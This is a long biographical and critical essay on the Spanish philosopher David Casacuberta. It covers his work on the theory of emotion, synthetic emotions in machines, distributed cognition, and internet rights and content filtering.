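# David Casacuberta: career and work from the philosophy of emotion to the ethics of artificial intelligence

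## Who is David Casacuberta, and what has his career been?

David Casacuberta is a philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis on emotion and is now a tenured lecturer at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). He studies how artificial intelligence affects society and people's thinking, especially in health and biomedicine. In the 1990s he was the first president of Fronteras Electrónicas España, a group that defended civil liberties on the internet. He later wrote a prize-winning book on digital culture, and he now publishes on algorithmic bias, meaning systematic error in a computer system's outputs that disadvantages some groups of people. He often signs academic work with his full surname, Casacuberta Sevilla, so a search under the shorter form can miss some of it.

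### Education and post at the UAB

Casacuberta took his first degree at the UAB in 1991 and his doctorate there in October 1997. His doctoral thesis, *¿Qué es una emoción?* ("What is an emotion?"), was supervised by the philosopher J. D. Quesada. He also has a master's degree in cognitive science and language, presumably earned between the two. It is listed without a date on the page *David Casacuberta* from EINA, a Barcelona design school where he teaches.

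The year he joined the UAB's teaching staff is less clear. His UAB profile gives no starting date, and neither do EINA or the publishers and cultural centres that have printed biographies of him. He was teaching philosophy of science there by about 2010, as described in Interacció's *Casacuberta, David*, a page the Barcelona provincial council put up after he spoke at its 2010 conference on cultural policy. He may well have started earlier. His colleague Jordi Vallverdú's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a project they shared from 2005 that carried a UAB project number, though this doesn't prove that the university employed Casacuberta at the time.

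For part of the 2000s he also worked outside philosophy, at Trànsit Projectes, an organisation that runs cultural projects. He was project manager and scientific coordinator there for several European Union projects, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor David Casacuberta*, an old biography from an American body concerned with technological risk. The projects dealt with "e-inclusion", the use of digital technology to prevent social exclusion. His university work reflected the same interest. According to Interacció, he coordinated the e-learning programme of the UAB's Faculty of Arts and co-directed a postgraduate course in community cultural development, which Trànsit ran with the UAB and the town council of Granollers. He also assessed proposals for the EU's eContent programme on digital content and advised several cultural centres in and around Barcelona.

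Sources differ on his job title. The Lifeboat Foundation calls him "professor", as does the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona, both in CCCB's *David Casacuberta* (2017) and on the undated page of its research arm, CCCB Lab. The UAB's own profile calls him "tenured lecturer", which is the more reliable title, although the university's page for his research group lists him as "associate lecturer". The discrepancy probably comes from translation. In Spanish and Catalan, a *profesor* or *professor* is anyone who teaches at a university, while the holder of a chair is a *catedrático*. Plaza y Valdés' *Notas biográficas* (2021) makes this distinction, calling Casacuberta a *profesor* and his older colleague Anna Estany a *catedrática emérita*.

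### What the two fields study

Casacuberta teaches philosophy of science, the study of how the sciences produce knowledge and what makes it reliable. Philosophers of science examine concepts, laws, theories and explanatory models. They disagree about which of these is the basic unit, as Estany remarks in a 2026 abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

Philosophy of cognitive science is the neighbouring field closest to his thesis. It examines what the sciences of the mind assume and explain about thinking, feeling and perceiving. For example, if a psychologist measures how fear narrows attention, a philosopher might ask what the experiment counts as fear. Some of the questions are broader. A 2014 abstract on PhilPeople is about the role that the idea that thinking can extend into tools outside the body plays in theories of cognitive science.

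*La medicina en el contexto académico* (Casacuberta Sevilla and Estany, 2021) is a fair example of his work in the philosophy of science. It is the introduction to a book on medicine that also includes a chapter by him on algorithmic bias, and it addresses the old question of what kind of science medicine is. Physics and biology describe the world, while medicine uses their findings mainly to make people well. Casacuberta and Estany therefore classify medicine as a "design science", an idea they take from the American social scientist Herbert Simon and the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto. A design science sets out what people should do to change the world, with technology as their instrument.

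Following the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński, Casacuberta and Estany write the typical statement of such a science as a rule rather than a law of nature: if you want A and you are in situation B, you have to do C. The rule has a theoretical base (C causes A in situation B), a technical base (the instruments exist) and a behavioural base (the actions somebody has to carry out). A treatment can therefore be based on sound biology and still fail because a clinic lacks the equipment or nobody follows the procedure.

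They support this with a study by Bryan Lawson, which they take from the design theorist Nigel Cross. Lawson gave scientists and designers coloured blocks to arrange according to certain rules. The scientists first tried to discover the hidden rule, while the designers tried to make a good arrangement and learned a good deal about the rule as they worked. Lawson also studied young designers and concluded that the habit comes with training. Casacuberta and Estany think a doctor's everyday work is closer to the designers' situation, because information is missing, time is short and the problem changes as the work goes on. The comparison may be a little too neat, since diagnosis looks much like searching for the hidden rule. Still, it explains why a philosopher of science might spend time with designers, as Casacuberta has for years.

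### Collaborators and research groups

Most of his work since the 2000s has been joint work, and four names recur:

- Jordi Vallverdú is a UAB philosopher of computing and cognition who took his doctorate there in 2002 and now works on causal reasoning in machine learning, as ICREA's *Jordi Vallverdú Segura* sets out (ICREA is the Catalan institution that funds his research post).
- Anna Estany is emeritus professor of philosophy of science at the UAB and writes on how sciences change and on the sciences of design.
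- Ariel Guersenzvaig teaches at ELISAVA, a design and engineering school in Barcelona, and has a doctorate in design theory and a master's degree in ethics.
- Àngel Puyol is Professor of Ethics at the UAB, where, as GEHUCT notes, he works on bioethics and theories of justice.

GEHUCT is the research group that Puyol directs. Its initials stand, in Catalan, for the Group of Humanistic Studies on Science and Technology, and its members apply ethics and the theory of knowledge to the same scientific questions. GEHUCT dates its history from 2005, when the Catalan research system recognised it as a "consolidated group". Vallverdú lists a seminar that GEHUCT organised at the UAB in June 2002, so the name is older. The group studied the role of error in the growth of knowledge from 2005 to 2009, and neuroscience and its implications for ethics from 2010 to 2013. Since 2014 its main subject has been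 the philosophy of public health.

It is not clear when Casacuberta joined GEHUCT, but its 2019 poster *Estudis Humanístics sobre Ciència i Tecnologia* lists him among the group's twelve members. By the group's own figures, the Catalan government gave it 38,264 euros in basic funding for 2017 to 2021 and 40,000 euros for 2022 to 2024. These sums are modest, so members have paid for larger research projects with separate grants.

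In August 2019 several members of the group held a seminar on biomedical science at an international congress on the philosophy of science in Prague. GEHUCT reports that Casacuberta introduced the seminar and then gave a talk on tools for reaching agreement when people in the biosciences differ over ethics or evidence. Puyol spoke on solidarity and medical data, and Estany on design. GEHUCT also reports that Casacuberta, Puyol, Estany and a younger colleague, Alger Sans, presented a workshop at the online edition of the World Congress on Public Health during the coronavirus pandemic.

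It is less certain whether he also belonged to TECNOCOG, a UAB group on technology and cognition. Vallverdú lists it among his own affiliations and was a researcher on its 2005 to 2008 project on using cognitive science to design technological objects. Plaza y Valdés mentions the group in its entries for Vallverdú and the physicist Rosa María Herrera, but Casacuberta's entry mentions only GEHUCT. The one indirect link is that Plaza y Valdés connects TECNOCOG with Vallverdú's research on biomedical innovation, and Casacuberta co-led a project on that subject. He most likely worked alongside the group without being a formal member.

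His other regular affiliation is with BioInformatics Barcelona, an association that promotes the computer analysis of biological and medical data. He sits on its working group for ethics, security and regulation. The association also offered a course on big data and artificial intelligence to public health and hospital managers from Spain's autonomous communities. Casacuberta wrote the material on ethics and the theory of knowledge, and taught it at the in-person sessions. The managers were an unusual audience for a philosopher, since they may have to decide whether a hospital buys a system.

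### Teaching at the design schools

EINA describes him as a lecturer and researcher at the UAB and at EINA. He also teaches on postgraduate courses in cultural management, contemporary art theory and the design of digital technologies. CCCB Lab lists him as co-director of ELISAVA's master's degree in design and the direction of web projects. That page is undated and later biographies omit the post, so he has probably left it. ELISAVA is also Guersenzvaig's school, which may be how the two came to write together.

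### Funded projects

The UAB shows five funded projects on his profile. He took part in each as an investigator, with somebody else in the lead.

| Project | Dates | Lead researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AppPhil: applied philosophy for the value-based design of social network apps | April 2018 to April 2021 | Pilar Dellunde |
| Detecting and removing bias in COVID-19 triage and location algorithms | October 2020 to October 2023 | Àngel Puyol |
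| European Performing Science Night | April to October 2021 | Pilar Orero |
| Philosophical applications and limits of generative AI | September 2024 to December 2028 | Jordi Vallverdú |
| Politics and ethics of public health | September 2024 to December 2028 | Àngel Puyol |

AppPhil brought philosophers together to work on how makers of social network apps could build values into their designs. Vallverdú lists its budget as 86,283 euros and its dates as 2018 to 2019, but he made his list while the work was still under way, and the UAB says it ran until 2021.

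The COVID-19 project dealt with triage algorithms, which help decide which patients get care first. A biased algorithm can give some groups lower priority. The BBVA Foundation, a Spanish bank's charitable arm, funded the project with 72,098 euros under the humanities heading of its coronavirus programme, according to GEHUCT. Puyol's twelve-person team included Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig, and some of Casacuberta's most direct work on medical AI came from the project.

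That list omits the project in which he had the most say, "Epistemological innovation: the case of the biomedical sciences", which he and Vallverdú jointly headed from 2018 to 2021 with funding from the Spanish science ministry. The Prague seminar of 2019 grew partly out of it. Vallverdú also lists the earlier joint project, on synthetic emotions in technological environments, which ran from 2005 to 2015. Synthetic emotions are states that engineers build into a machine to serve some of the functions that emotions serve in people and animals. The two projects suggest roughly when biomedicine became a main subject for him, but they overlap with too much of his other work to date the change precisely.

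Casacuberta has two current projects, both running until the end of 2028. He and Vallverdú are the only investigators on the first, which is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. Estany and four others are outside collaborators. The second project, on public health, is much larger. Puyol leads it with the political philosopher Daniel Gamper, and Casacuberta is one of six investigators, with a long list of collaborators.

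## What has he argued about emotion and cognition?

Casacuberta holds that emotions are part of rational thought, because they show people which of their goals matters most at a given moment. He set out this view in his book *Qué es una emoción* (Crítica, Barcelona, 2000), which presumably grew out of his 1997 thesis, as the two have almost the same title.

The book's main claim is that an emotion readjusts a person's goals and plans in light of that person's values. Casacuberta and Vallverdú (2010), in *Emociones sintéticas*, summarise the account before applying it to machines. Every living thing, they write, has a hierarchy of goals. Survival and reproduction are at the top, a good job is lower down, and buying the new Arcade Fire record is near the bottom. The highest goals usually go unnoticed because nothing threatens them. But if someone is crossing the street to buy the record and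 a driver runs a red light, fear makes survival the most urgent goal. The record stops mattering, and the pedestrian jumps out of the way.

An emotion in this sense has to meet two conditions. First, part of the reaction must be automatic and universal, like ducking or making a frightened face. Fear may also lead someone to phone the police, but the call isn't part of the emotion. Second, the emotion must always come with a sensation, strong or faint. If two people run from danger, one in panic and the other calm, only the first is afraid.

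Casacuberta and Vallverdú support the link between emotion and reason by citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the prefrontal lobe. One office worker would start a letter, get up after two minutes to tidy the filing cabinet, make a phone call, begin a report and then go back to the letter. They argue that without emotion he had no motivation, so he couldn't tell which task mattered. This is good evidence that people need emotions to make ordinary decisions, but weaker evidence for their further claim that emotions are rational in the great majority of cases. They support that claim mostly with examples, such as fleeing a fire or refusing spoiled food, and a sceptic could reply with examples of irrational emotion, such as grudges and panics.

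Casacuberta also co-wrote *Emoción*, a psychology text for distance learners, with Limonero García and others. Limonero García, the lead author, is a psychologist who studies the emotions that illness and approaching death produce. The Lifeboat Foundation lists another book by Casacuberta, *La mente humana: cinco enigmas y cien preguntas* ("The human mind: five enigmas and a hundred questions").

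### The case against William James

Casacuberta rejects the bodily-feeling theory of William James, the American philosopher and psychologist whose 1884 article was also called "What is an Emotion?". James held that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body, such as a pounding heart, a churning gut, sweat or tears. On this view, we are sad because we cry, not the other way round.

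Casacuberta attacks this theory in *Actualidad de la concepción cartesiana de las emociones*, a four-page defence of Descartes. The paper came out in *Descartes. Allò racional i allò real* (1999), an issue of the UAB philosophy journal *Enrahonar*, but he probably wrote it earlier. He calls it a *comunicación*, the Spanish word for a conference paper, and the same issue includes a speech given in Barcelona's city hall on 31 March 1996, the 400th anniversary year of Descartes's birth. So he may well have had these objections before he finished the thesis.

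He first cites the neurologist Oliver Sacks on patients who have completely lost proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving, but who still feel emotions as well as anyone else. This evidence against James is weaker than it looks, because James's examples are mostly about the heart, the gut and the skin, and a person who can't feel where her legs are may still feel her heart race. A real counterexample would be a patient who had lost those sensations too but whose emotions had stayed the same.

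Casacuberta next objects that some emotions go unnoticed. People blush without realising it, or concentrate so hard on an annoying situation that they miss their own growing anger. He argues that if an emotion is a perception of an inner state, an unconscious emotion should be as impossible as an unconscious toothache.

He also objects that James's account leaves emotions unable to explain what people do. "His fear drove him to jump out of the window" is a good explanation, but it seems to stop being one if the fear is replaced with a fast pulse, heavy sweating, an odd feeling in the stomach and open pores. He makes the closely related point that some emotions need an object. Nobody can be in love without being in love with someone in particular.

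Casacuberta thinks that the points about unnoticed emotions and explanation defeat any theory on which emotions are perceptions, whatever they are perceptions of. That is a much broader claim, and a defender of James has a good reply. Perceptions can be unconscious. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see. Casacuberta mentions blindsight in a footnote, allows that an unconscious toothache might be possible in a similar case, and then dismisses it as a curious malfunction. But his argument requires an unconscious toothache to be impossible, so allowing that it might be possible weakens the argument more than he admits. Perceptions also often cause actions, as when the sight of an oncoming car makes a pedestrian jump.

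The American philosopher Jesse Prinz developed this kind of reply in *Gut Reactions* (2004). He argues that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes and can be unconscious, but that they also represent something about the person's situation. Fear represents danger by registering the racing heart, roughly as a smoke alarm indicates a fire by detecting smoke. Fear can therefore explain the jump from the window. Prinz wrote after Casacuberta's paper, and he defends James's theory partly by changing it, since he gives bodily feelings an evaluative role that James had not clearly given them.

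The objection about love is the strongest. A racing heart might represent danger or loss, but it can hardly single out a particular person, so a follower of James has to add a thought about that person. The complaint about explanation is partly right too. James also wrote that we are afraid because we tremble or run, and if running is one of the changes that make up the fear, the fear comes too late to cause the running.

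In the 2010 article, Casacuberta and Vallverdú say that every emotion must include a sensation, but they also allow for unconscious anger, which makes us treat someone badly and then invent reasons why they deserved it. These claims are in tension, though they are compatible if the angry person feels something without recognising it as anger, an explanation James could also give.

### Rescuing Descartes

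The main target of the 1990s paper was a historical claim by the philosopher William Lyons, who in his book *Emotion* treated Descartes as the father of the bodily-feeling theory. Lyons granted that Descartes's theory included evaluation, the judgement that something is good, bad or threatening. But he said Descartes treated evaluation as one of the causes of an emotion and took the emotion itself to be a special perception in the soul.

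Casacuberta thinks this is unfair to Descartes, and he quotes two passages from *The Passions of the Soul*. In article 53, on surprise, Descartes writes that when we first meet an object and judge it to be new or very different from what we knew, this makes us wonder at it. In article 102, on love, he describes a process that begins when the understanding represents a lovable object. Movements in the muscles, gut and blood follow, and the "spirits", the fine fluid that Descartes thought ran through the nerves, strengthen the impression the object has made on the brain. This forces the soul to dwell on the thought of the object, and Descartes writes that the passion of love consists only in this.

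The passage on love is the better evidence, as Casacuberta says. It places the thought of the beloved inside the emotion, which Lyons denied. The passage on surprise is inconclusive, because the judgement comes first and produces the wonder, as Lyons would expect. Lyons could also cite article 27, which Casacuberta doesn't discuss. There Descartes defines the passions in general as perceptions, feelings or emotions of the soul that movements of the spirits cause and maintain. Descartes may not have been consistent.

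Lyons's reading still appears in *¿Emociones racionales?*, where Peres Díaz (2015) traces the classical theories of emotion to a Cartesian root and faults them for leaving out cognition. By contrast, Rodríguez Sutil (1998) argued in *Emoción y cognición. James, más de cien años después* that research on emotion had progressed slowly partly because theorists gave too much weight to cognition.

Casacuberta also objected to Damasio's *Descartes' Error*, which blamed Descartes for the neglect of emotion. He found it annoying that scientists overlooked how much Descartes had anticipated. In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Ekman and others defended the idea that a few basic emotions make up all the rest. Descartes had already named six: wonder, love, hatred, desire, joy and sadness. Casacuberta used Damasio's patient cases in his later work, so his objection was to Damasio's history rather than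 his account of the brain.

### Synthetic emotions

If emotions help people choose, a machine without them might lack part of intelligence. This idea led Casacuberta to study synthetic emotions with Vallverdú. They edited the *Handbook of research on synthetic emotions and sociable robotics* (2009), a large collection in which an international group of specialists covered both the simulation of emotions and their development in computers and robots.

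Casacuberta and Vallverdú borrow an everyday example from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard of a teaching program that tells a student for the eighteenth time that the answer is wrong and to try again. A human teacher would have noticed the student's frustration long before. A program could detect it most easily from heart rate, breathing and skin conductivity, but they expect few people would tolerate the sensors. Analysing tone of voice and facial expression is less intrusive, though they warn that any machine that records emotions raises privacy problems. Casacuberta had also tried a more playful project, which he described in 2004. The program, made as experimental art, chose music with enough emotional coherence for a listener to remark that the computer must be in a very bad mood.

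None of this requires the machine to feel anything. Kismet, a robot face built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could respond to people's emotions with expressions of its own, but Casacuberta and Vallverdú say it only simulated emotions and had none. They think this is irrelevant for practical purposes but matters a great deal for a theory of emotion, and they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet.

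They wanted to get closer to the real thing by starting from something very simple. Many engineers had worked from the top down, giving a program symbols and rules about the world. Casacuberta and Vallverdú followed the roboticist Rodney Brooks in working from the bottom up, with simple reactions to signals from sensors. Their first attempt, in the late 2000s, was The Panic Room, a simulation of a space that detects danger and reacts to it. It worked in this way:

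1. Sensors sent in signals about the surroundings.
2. The system labelled each signal as negative or positive, which stood for pain or pleasure.
3. The label changed how the system processed the signals that came next.
4. The label could also set off an automatic response to a possible danger.

They called the two states "protoemotions" because the states had some, but not all, of the core properties of an emotion. A second version, TPR 2.0, had a clearer display, a database that stored the paths taken through the simulation, and a small memory, so that the system could begin to learn from experience. In a later program, Game of Emotions, they used genetic algorithms, which vary candidate solutions and keep the better ones over many generations, to study how complex emotions might emerge from the two simple states.

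The Panic Room matches part of Casacuberta's theory, since a danger signal changes what the system attends to next. But its makers built in its responses, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how emotions arise in animals. It also fails his second condition, because there is no reason to think it felt anything. Casacuberta and Vallverdú accept that building a machine with genuine emotions would first require answering hard questions about consciousness. Even so, they end the 2010 article by proposing artificial environments that actually have pain or pleasure.

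He and Vallverdú applied the subject to medicine in *Ethical and technical aspects of emotions to create empathy in medical machines* (2015), a chapter in a book on machine medical ethics. The reasoning of the 2010 article implies that the designer of a care robot could ignore whether the robot feels sympathy, as long as patients do better with it. Patients might disagree, especially if they later learned that the sympathy was simulated.

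The preference for bodies and sensors over rules became a general view of the mind. In *Embodying cognition*, Casacuberta, Ayala and Vallverdú argue that intelligence depends less on algorithms than on an embodied agent's continuous interaction with the world. They thought algorithmic artificial intelligence had shown its limits. Programs without bodies have since learned to do a great deal, which counts against this view as a forecast, but it could still be right about people and animals.

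### Distributed cognition

In the 2010 article, Casacuberta and Vallverdú had already complained that the main works on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can be spread over several people and their tools, ignored emotion. They cited research in which 80 to 95% of people talked to others about an emotional experience in the days after it. In *Contributions of Socially Distributed Cognition to Social Epistemology* (2012), Estany and Casacuberta applied distributed cognition to testimony, what we know because others have told us.

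The most concrete case is *La relevancia de los recursos cognitivos en un entrenamiento de natación sincronizada* (2018), a study of synchronised swimming by Muntanyola-Saura, Casacuberta and Estany. In spring 2012 they followed the Spanish Olympic team in training, a few months before it won silver in the duet and bronze in the team event in London. They filmed with two cameras, interviewed coaches and swimmers, and used annotation software to transcribe gestures and glances as well as talk. The routines were still changing, so the researchers could watch the team decide what to keep.

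Most changes began when the head coach, Anna Tarrés, and her assistant, Beth Fernández, saw that something wasn't working and agreed on a change, sometimes with the lead swimmers. Swimmers suggested changes less often, but some of their suggestions mattered just as much to the final routine. Other changes came from watching the video, which could show that swimmers were out of time with each other, that a sequence was too hard for the team, or that a scene looked nothing like what they had imagined.

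Muntanyola-Saura and colleagues describe the swimmers' aids with two terms from psychology. "Scaffolding" is support that lets people do what they couldn't manage alone, and an "affordance" is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer. Three aids stood out:

- **Gestures.** Swimmers and coaches moved two fingers to stand for legs kicking upside down. Before a run the duet would float in the water and go through the sequence with their hands.
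- **Teammates.** The sight of the others starting to sink reminded a swimmer that it was time to sink too.
- **Video.** Cameras above and below the water showed the swimmers what they couldn't see while they were upside down.

They conclude that no single person directed the revisions. The coaches had the central role, but the swimmers and the video also shaped the result. This is convincing as a description of how the team worked, but some of the details are less well supported. They take the finger gesture to be natural rather than conventional, partly because they understood it at first sight, but they were beside a pool full of swimmers, which may have made its meaning clear. They also give no counts for the three kinds of change, and they had no team without video for comparison. The analysis leaves out emotion, which Casacuberta had wanted to bring into this field.

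A team can share its thinking even when it has a powerful head coach. Casacuberta and Estany (2021) discuss a comparable case in *La cognición distribuida en el pensamiento de Ronald Giere*: the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship. The American philosopher of science Ronald Giere argued that, despite the ship's hierarchy, the crew and their instruments formed one system for producing knowledge, much like the people and machines in a physics laboratory.

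Giere put limits on the idea, and Casacuberta and Estany largely agree with him. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina had suggested that in high-energy physics the knower is the experiment itself rather than any individual physicist. Giere thought this came close to attributing consciousness to the experiment. He preferred to say that instruments are part of the system but only the humans in it are knowers, which avoids positing a group mind.

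Giere also denied that such a system is simply a computer. In a particle accelerator, most of what happens is physical: particles speed up, collide and break apart, and computers analyse the signals only at the end. In his example, a falling ball doesn't calculate its height from the formula *y* = *h* − ½*gt*², and air resistance and small variations in gravity keep it from following the formula exactly. The example isn't decisive, because someone who thinks the universe computes could reply that the ball is computing a more complicated formula. Casacuberta and Estany still find the argument very relevant now that some writers expect machine learning to make scientific theories unnecessary. For Giere, a result becomes scientific knowledge only once people make it public.

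Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that Giere's version still has all the marks of individual cognition. This worry is fair for the swimmers too. If only people can know things, it isn't obvious what we gain by calling the underwater camera part of the thinking rather than a very useful aid. The best answer is probably the practical one that nobody could explain how the team arrived at its routine without mentioning the camera.

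## How did he come to write about internet rights and digital culture?

Casacuberta came to internet rights as a campaigner. He was the first president of Fronteras Electrónicas España (FrEE), a civil-liberties group founded in 1996 in reaction to an American law, and he was already campaigning for free speech online when he finished his doctorate in October 1997. His academic paper on internet rights, written with Max Senges, followed in 2008.

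The law was the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in February 1996. It criminalised sending "indecent" material to minors over the internet. The Act did not list banned words, but "indecent" was vague enough to worry people who published medical texts on breast cancer. The Spanish lawyer Sánchez Almeida (2004), in *República Internet*, a collection of his talks and articles, overstates the law's reach when he writes that it would have outlawed the word "breasts" even in such a text. Groups in many countries organised against the law, and the US Supreme Court struck down its indecency provisions in June 1997.

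Until the summer of 2000, FrEE issued statements whenever it saw a threat to free expression online. It then dissolved, mainly because its members thought they had achieved their goals. The Spanish Senate had drawn up a declaration of internet rights that included many of their positions, among them the principle that no public or private power may restrict freedom on the network. The members' view was optimistic, because a declaration isn't a law. By 2004 Sánchez Almeida was attacking a reform of the Spanish penal code that he thought could criminalize publishing details of security flaws.

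Casacuberta also wrote for Kriptópolis, a Spanish website on privacy and computer security. His article *El efecto Gilmore* ("The Gilmore effect"), which seems to date from January 2000, is named after John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American online civil liberties group. Gilmore had remarked that the internet treats censorship as damage and finds a way around it. In Sánchez Almeida's account of the effect, when a government or company tries to suppress a document, hundreds of copies appear around the world within days, and the document becomes much better known than if the censor had left it alone.

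Gilmore's remark is partly about engineering, since the network can send data by another route when a line fails. But the network can't detect that someone has censored a document. People have to care enough about the document to copy it, so the effect is strongest for documents that already have an audience. The effect is also easy to overestimate, because a document that a censor removes quietly and successfully never becomes a famous example. Others later called much the same pattern the "Streisand effect".

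In another Kriptópolis article he attacked software patents, which he said would let companies patent absurdities such as marking a document in two colours. He also wrote a dictionary of cyber-rights, the *Diccionario de Ciberderechos*, with José Luis Martín Mas. Kriptópolis hosted it, and Sánchez Almeida recommended it to people who wanted to learn more.

### Filters and the Senate

On 16 June 1998 Casacuberta testified as FrEE's president before the Spanish Senate's special committee on computer networks. The committee heard a wide range of outsiders, including a professor of social psychology and a representative of a disability organisation at a later session on 3 November (Comisión Especial sobre Redes Informáticas, 1998). FrEE put Casacuberta's testimony on its website, and Sánchez Almeida summarised the part about filtering software in a talk in November 2000. Sánchez Almeida was an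 ally, so his summary is sympathetic, and it leaves out anything the senators said in reply.

Filters were then the moderate alternative to a law like the American one. In 1996 the European Commission had backed industry self-regulation and tools that let users screen out unwanted content. Some of these tools read invisible labels that a site's owner or an outside firm had attached to its pages. Others didn't need labels and either blocked a list of forbidden sites or searched each page for forbidden words. Casacuberta told the senators that such programs failed in four ways.

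He said that children could switch them off. A simple password protected the program, and many children could work it out without their parents knowing.

He also complained that the programs blocked the wrong pages. A filter that looked for "breasts" shut women out of mastectomy support groups. One that looked for "naked" blocked amateur astronomy pages, which describe what can be seen with the naked eye. (He wrote *ojo desnudo*, a literal translation that Spanish speakers seldom use, so he may have taken the example from English.) Filters had also classed a human-rights page about torture under the Argentine dictatorship as fetishistic pornography. Some pages, such as a frank guide to AIDS for teenagers, would be hard for a person to label too.

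The programs also let through much of what they were supposed to stop. They searched for words in a few languages and couldn't recognise photographs, so a child could easily open a pornographic page in Indonesian.

Finally, the companies encrypted their lists of blocked pages so that competitors couldn't copy them. As a result, parents couldn't know what their children couldn't see, or disagree with it.

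The cancer and astronomy cases are convincing because the fault lies in the method of filtering pages by a list of words. If the programmer takes "breasts" off the list, the filter lets through the support groups but also some of the pornography. Casacuberta said the results would be disastrous until artificial intelligence systems could really understand what was on a page. Language models now come close to this, and online platforms use them to judge posts by their meaning in context.

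Better software wouldn't fix the secrecy, though. A filter could classify every page correctly and still apply rules that parents had never seen and might reject. Casacuberta took up a similar problem much later, in his work on opaque and biased algorithms. His other complaints show that the filters of 1998 were bad, but not that they were useless. A parent who can't watch a child all afternoon might reasonably accept a crude filter, at least for a young child who can't guess the password. Sánchez Almeida thought the decision belonged only to parents and teachers. A parent who installs a filter does make a decision of a sort, but can't find out exactly which rules the filter applies.

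### Old rights in a new setting

By the mid-2000s there was a campaign for an Internet Bill of Rights, whose best-known advocate was the Italian legal scholar Stefano Rodotà. Casacuberta joined it. *The Internet Bill of Rights project* (Musiani, 2009) counts him among the campaign's prominent supporters and quotes a paper that he presented in Rio de Janeiro in November 2007 with J.-M. Duart and Max Senges, who was then at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. The published version, *Do we need new rights in Cyberspace?* (Casacuberta and Senges, 2008), concludes that we don't need new rights.

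Casacuberta and Senges were arguing against two groups. Utopians such as John Perry Barlow, who had published a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" in 1996, thought the internet had left the old legal order behind. Others thought technology had made privacy obsolete. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued that since cameras and servers record us anyway, citizens should turn the cameras on the powerful as well. Casacuberta and Senges think both groups make the same mistake, because the rights have not changed, even though some of the conditions that used to support them have gone.

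They explain this with an idea from the philosopher of language John Perry, which they call the "inarticulate element", a fact that a conversation depends on but nobody mentions. If you ask someone in a bar what time it is, you don't add "in this time zone". But two people chatting online might agree to meet again at 13:00 and miss each other because they live in different time zones. They now have to state the time zone because the internet has removed a shared assumption, not because it has created a new kind of time.

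Privacy relies on many facts of this kind. A woman crossing a crowded square in a foreign city is in full view, but she keeps much of her privacy because nobody there knows who she is. People who post a letter assume that nobody will open the envelope on the way. Online, an administrator may be able to read the email, and servers can record every page a person visits. Casacuberta and Senges conclude that a bill of rights should contain:

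1. a ranking of rights that says which should prevail when they clash, and why;
2. the unspoken conditions that each right depends on offline, and which of them fail online;
3. the legal, political or technical instruments that would restore those conditions.

The ranking can't be a fixed one. They list about ten clashes, such as free expression against the protection of minorities from hate speech, or users' privacy against the police's need to trace criminals, and think each case needs a judgement in context.

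Their main tool for protecting privacy is cryptography. In the public-key system, each user has two keys, one published and one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the secret key can read it, so encryption keeps the message private as an envelope does a letter. The owner can also sign a message with the secret key, and the recipient can check the signature with the published one. The signature identifies the sender in place of a face or voice.

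Governments often object that criminals use encryption too. Casacuberta and Senges reply by distinguishing privacy from secrecy. Privacy is a person's right to decide who has access to her messages, documents and purchases, while secrecy in their sense means hiding a crime. They compare encryption to the blinds in a house, which a criminal may also close, rather than to a ski mask in a bank. The distinction has limited practical use, because nobody can tell a private message from a secret one without reading it. Their better reply is that nobody wants to ban email, even though people use it to send death threats.

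Cryptography is a less complete remedy than Casacuberta and Senges suggest. It protects data from eavesdroppers, but not from the company that has to read the data to provide the service. Their own list of clashes includes one between users' privacy and the advertising that Google and Yahoo sold using user profiles. Encrypting the connection to Google wouldn't stop Google from building a profile. They also propose measures that would help, such as requiring sites to tell people what data they record and to make the data anonymous or let people remove it, but they mention these only briefly.

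The comparison with time zones also makes the problem look easier than it is. The two people in the chat can work out the correct time to meet once they know their zones, but there may be no correct answer to which of the old conditions we should restore. For example, following someone around a city used to take several people and a lot of money, which protected almost everybody from being followed. We can know that this protection has gone without knowing whether it was part of the right to privacy or just a lucky side effect of the expense.

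They want a right to use cryptography, ownership of the data one produces and a right to minimal internet access for everyone, all of which could fairly be called new rights. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000 had already listed the protection of personal data separately from respect for private life. Poullet and Dinant (2007), in *Vers nous principis de protecció de dades en un nou entorn TIC*, argued that changes in the internet called for five new principles of data protection, one of which was encryption with reversible anonymity. So people who disagreed about whether anything new was needed could recommend much the same thing.

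The disagreement is probably partly about words. Still, the conservative wording has a practical argument in its favor, since a government that has already accepted a right to privacy can hardly say it never agreed to protect it online. Spain's government similarly defines digital rights in La Moncloa's *Digital rights* (2025) as the extension of citizens' existing rights to the digital environment.

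Enforcement was a harder problem. APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, reported that critics worried the bill might not bind governments, companies or individuals. Casacuberta and Senges expected ratification to be voluntary at first. They suggested the International Criminal Court as a model for settling disputes, which is an odd choice because that court tries individuals for crimes such as genocide.

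Casacuberta is also less opposed to filters in this paper than he was before. He and Senges suggest that search technology could detect hate speech, and that the law could then oblige providers to remove it where minority rights weigh more. They also imagine labels attached to web addresses, with a page where the public could read and debate a site's classification before entering. Open debate would answer his earlier complaint about secret lists, but the AIDS guide for teenagers would still be just as hard to label.

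### The public as creator

Between the Senate testimony and the paper with Senges, Casacuberta turned to what people make online. Gedisa, in Barcelona, published his book *Creación colectiva* ("Collective creation") in 2003. Some sources date it to 2018, but Interacció listed it around 2010, so 2018 is probably the date of a reissue or an electronic edition. The book won the Epson Foundation's Eusebi Colomer prize, which CCCB Lab describes as an award for essays on how new technology changes society and on the philosophical and ethical questions it raises.

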